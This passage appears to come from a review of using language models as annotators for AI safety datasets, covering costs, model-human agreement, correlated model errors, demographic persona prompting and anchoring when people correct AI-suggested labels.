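| One crowdworker (estimate) | $130 | 7.8 hours |

The three models chosen to label hate speech were Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They could label the whole dataset for about $160, whereas three crowdworkers per post would cost about $38,000.

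In a third arrangement, people and models label the same items. *AICompanionBench* (2026) contains conversations with AI companions that a model had flagged as potentially unsafe. One trained annotator placed each of the 2,123 conversations in one of nine categories, and six open-weight models did the same. The kappa between the annotator and the models was 0.59. The annotator then reviewed the labels alongside the models' predictions and decided the final ones. The dataset is meant to test models as safety judges, so this last step may favour judges that resemble those six models.

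Projects can also reserve human annotators for items that are hard for models. For AIMS, Ferrao and colleagues divided the uncertain band of classifier scores into six equal parts and gave each annotator one part. This covered the band evenly, but it makes it hard to tell whether an annotator was strict or received more harmful prompts. Beck describes a similar approach for satellite images, in which a model's stated uncertainty helped reduce the experts' workload.

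If a project sends people only the items on which the models are uncertain, nobody checks the items that a model labels confidently but wrongly. The project therefore also needs people to label a random sample of the items on which the models were confident.

### Disagreement between models

Oesterling and colleagues compared five AI annotators on BeaverTails replies in the drugs and weapons category: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Each pair, including models from the same family, gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the items. This suggests that a project that switches from one AI annotator to another could change 10–20% of its labels, though three of the five models were small and newer models may differ.

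The paper suggests that relabelling BeaverTails with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. This is only a rough guess because it extends the models' disagreement rate in one harm category to human annotators and the whole dataset.

Some disagreement between models is useful, because a majority vote can correct mistakes that only one of them makes. Suppose three models each mislabel 15% of items. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on about 6%. If they all fail on the same items, it will be wrong on 15%, the same as a single model.

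### How many people a panel of models is worth

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measured how much independent opinion a large panel of models contains. Three of its four datasets come from ChaosNLI, a collection of language-reasoning questions with 100 human labels per item. In two of them, the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another, and in the third it is to choose the more plausible of two explanations. The 32 models that labelled these three datasets included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The fourth dataset, which is closer to safety labelling, has 1,000 online comments, each judged for toxicity by at least 50 people. A different set of 32 models labelled it.

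The main measure compares the split in the models' votes with the split in the human votes, then finds how many randomly chosen people would come equally close:

human-equivalent size = J / E

Here E is the average squared distance between the panel's split and the human split, and J is the squared distance expected from one random person. With m people, the expected squared distance falls to J/m.

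Suppose 40% of people call a comment toxic. One random person's answer has an expected squared distance of 0.48 from the true split. If all 32 models in a panel answer "not toxic", the panel's squared distance is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32. On that comment, the panel estimates the split as well as 0.48/0.32, or 1.5, people would.

A second measure treats the most common human answer as correct and looks at whether the models make the same mistakes:

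effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

In this formula, k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors.

| Task | Human-equivalent size of 32 models | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| How two sentences relate (MNLI) | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| How two sentences relate (SNLI) | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Which explanation is more plausible | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Toxic comments | 1.5 | 1.7 |

For toxic comments, 1.7 effective votes implies an average error correlation of about 0.58. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would supply only about 1.7 effective votes. Li and colleagues similarly project that, on the first measure, adding more models of the same kind would raise the sizes for the three reasoning tasks only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

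The human-equivalent sizes are low partly because each model gave a single answer, so 32 models that all correctly pick the majority view will still miss the 40% who disagree. A developer who wants only a majority label may not mind. The count of effective votes is just as low, and it is harder to dismiss because it concerns the majority answer.

Choosing models that make different mistakes works better than adding more models. On the toxic comments, a vote of the five most accurate models matched the human majority 68.5% of the time and was worth 1.2 people. (The researchers deliberately included many comments that divide people, so accuracy would probably be higher on ordinary comments.) Replacing one or two of the five with less accurate models that made different mistakes raised the panel's worth to about 1.5 people, the same as a panel of all 32 models. It also raised accuracy slightly.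 However, the researchers chose and tested these panels on the same comments, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

### Comparisons with human labels

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), an early comparison, used the 350 DICES conversations that more than 100 people had judged. It correlated each model's safety ratings with the share of people who called a conversation unsafe. GPT-4 reached 0.61 with its full rating scale and 0.59 when its ratings were reduced to safe or unsafe. The median human annotator reached 0.51, so GPT-4 predicted the crowd's opinion better than most individual annotators did. The average of three randomly chosen people reached 0.72. By a standard formula, the average of two people would reach about 0.64, slightly better than GPT-4.

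GPT-4 and the crowd also differed in consistent ways. In 27 conversations, most people flagged a problem but GPT-4 did not. In 17 of these, the chatbot had answered a request for medical, legal, financial or personal advice, usually with an innocuous reply. In 21 others, GPT-4 flagged a problem that most people did not, typically that the chatbot had repeated a stereotype or failed to challenge a hateful remark. More labels from GPT-4 would not have removed either pattern, although a more specific prompt might have.

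Later results vary widely with the task. *MME-Safety* (2026), a test set for models that handle both images and text, compared GPT-4o with the majority vote of 35 qualified annotators. The two agreed on the severity of 93.9% of items (kappa 0.90) and on 92.4% of answers about the models' replies (kappa 0.79). The check was small, since each person labelled only 20 samples, but it is good evidence that a model can apply a clear taxonomy much as people do.

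*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found much lower agreement, between 62% and 71% depending on the model. No model reached 60% on self-harm, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. According to the paper, other studies found higher agreement when models scored the safety of replies on an absolute scale. High agreement in one labelling format therefore doesn't show that a model is reliable in another, and a model with a good average can still do little better than chance in a particular category.

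In the election study, the models agreed with one another more than the crowdworkers did, as the table shows. The last column compares the vote of three models with the vote of three people, averaged over different sets of models.

| Category | Kappa between pairs of models | Kappa between pairs of people | Kappa between the two votes | Share of human-flagged posts that models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
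| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 81% |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 85% |

The models' votes matched the human votes better than individual people matched each other, partly because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's answer. For hate speech, the models still missed about a third of the posts that most crowdworkers had flagged. Individual models labelled between 33% and 59% of all posts as speculation, which makes the high figure for that label less impressive.

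Across all batches of annotations, human agreement (alpha) was only 0.15 for speculation and 0.18 for hate speech, so a model that doesn't match the human labels may not be wrong. The study's introduction reports a much higher average human alpha of 0.62, against 0.70 for the best combinations of models, but the 0.62 comes from only the best batch in each category.

*AltRA-Test* (November 2026) tests whether a model can join a panel of human annotators without weakening the opinion they share. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B all passed on DICES. The researchers then ran the test separately in 13 demographic groups. Only Gemma passed in all of them, and the other three models failed among Latinx annotators. With 13 tests, a model could fail one by chance, and the three failures aren't independent because they involve the same small group of annotators. Still, the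 result shows that a model can pass on the whole pool even when one group's labels don't support using it.

### Asking a model to answer for a group

If a default model matches some groups' views better than others, a developer might try telling it whose view to give. Researchers have tested two versions of this. One asks the model to estimate what share of a group would object to an item. The other gives the model a demographic profile and asks it to answer as someone who fits it.

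The first version has produced the more encouraging results. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 members of the relevant group. Models estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. It was also more accurate than individual people's estimates of the same percentage, which tended to be too low.

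A few labels are easy to outperform, however. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's yes-or-no answers will typically miss that figure by about 24 percentage points. A model can do better by estimating roughly how toxic the comment is, without any information specific to women. When Amin and colleagues separated sensitivity to group differences from general skill at the task, they found that people still did better under some conditions. They also expect models to do worse on narrow or rarely represented groups. Letting models reason first could make the estimates less accurate, apparently because the models shifted towards applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting opinion.

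Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, directly tested the effect of putting a demographic group's profile in the prompt. They had 23 open-weight models rate posts, comments and emails for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness on five-point scales. For each item, they compared the probabilities a model gave the five ratings with the ratings from a real group, once with that group's profile and once without, and scored the similarity from 0 to 1.

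Without a profile, every model was closest to White and college-educated annotators when the tasks were combined. Adding a profile made little difference on average for instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, but this average combined increases and decreases in similarity. On offensiveness, telling a model to answer as a Black annotator reduced its similarity to real Black annotators by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step further from their ratings. The reduction was 0.087 for the profile of a Black woman.

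The models' ratings seem to exaggerate how much each group differs from the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the overall average, but a Black annotator's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost identical to the average, but a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

This evidence has limits. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, the texts were all in English, and no minority profile worsened results on politeness. Profiles also improved results for every group in base models, which have not had instruction tuning. But those models started further from the human ratings, and annotation projects rarely use them.

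The two sets of results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Amin's test scores a model on how close it gets to a group's average, which is often near everyone else's average, while Occhipinti's test measures whether naming the group brings the model any closer. Movva and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 could not predict which DICES conversations Black, Asian or Latinx annotators would rate differently from White annotators. Such conversations are the reason a project recruits a diverse pool.

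*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about profiles and proposes using human labels to correct the models' estimates for each group. In an invented example, a model estimates that older people would object to 12% of a dataset. If the rate among older annotators on a random sample is 3 percentage points lower than the model predicted, the corrected estimate is 9%. This corrects the group's average but not the labels on individual items. The paper also warns that such a method can create extra work for annotators from underrepresented groups.

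### What happens when people correct AI labels

Showing people a pre-filled label saves time if they only have to confirm it, but they may accept a wrong one. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the carbon emissions experiment in Beck's thesis, in which 2,784 people checked supposed AI suggestions against tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results contained an error.

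The participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the full statistical model. In safety labelling, the two kinds of mistake may not offset each other, because a developer may care much more about missing a harmful item than about flagging a harmless one.

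Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. This is discouraging for safety projects, where an AI annotator is more likely to misread the policy than to make a typing error.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, and it didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them. The task also had objective answers, and anchoring could be stronger or weaker when people judge harm.

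Beck and colleagues also point out that annotators who all see the same suggestion may agree because of it, which makes agreement a poor measure of quality. A project can guard against this by leaving the suggestion off a random share of items and comparing the results. It can also include some deliberately wrong suggestions as checks, or ask annotators to record their own answer before they see the model's.

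### The case for and against AI annotators

Cost is the clearest argument for using AI models as annotators. Having three models label 10,000 short posts by vote would cost about $17 at the prices in the election study, while wages for three human annotators came to $16,250 in the earlier worked budget. Models would also cost more to run on longer conversations, but the gap is so large that a developer could relabel an entire dataset whenever the policy changed.

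Consistency is another advantage. A model can apply the same prompt to every item, without the incentive people have to save effort by skipping categories. This makes AI annotators attractive for labelling harm subcategories, which people often leave unmarked. However, models can also omit answers. In the election study, Gemini 2.0 Flash returned no answer on hate speech for about 4% of posts.

AI annotators also reduce people's exposure to disturbing material. The IndicSafe annotators read 3,000 replies instead of about 60,000. But each hour of the remaining work could be more distressing if a project sends people only the worst or most difficult items.

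However, models share mistakes that voting can't remove, and their default answers fit some groups better than others. They also apply the policy author's values to every item. A human annotator who thinks a rule is unfair to a religious minority can object at a calibration session or label differently, and either may alert the project. A model will usually apply the rule 60,000 times without flagging a problem.

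This last objection is weaker for projects with prescriptive instructions, because their human annotators are also supposed to apply the author's rule. The developer can publish the prompt, and critics can rerun it with different wording. The objection is much stronger when the labels are meant to record what people think, since a dataset with no human labels contains no evidence of that.

The evidence supports using AI annotators to apply a written policy to large training sets, provided people independently label a random sample from every language and harm category. It also supports using them to search for rare or secondary harms, which people can then confirm. One model, or a few chosen because they make different mistakes, will usually do nearly as well as a large panel.

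The evidence does not support using AI models to measure how people's opinions on an item differ, or to stand in for a group the project has not recruited. Test sets for AI judges need labels from people who have not seen any model's answer. Otherwise, a judge that makes the same mistakes as the labelling model would score well for repeating them.
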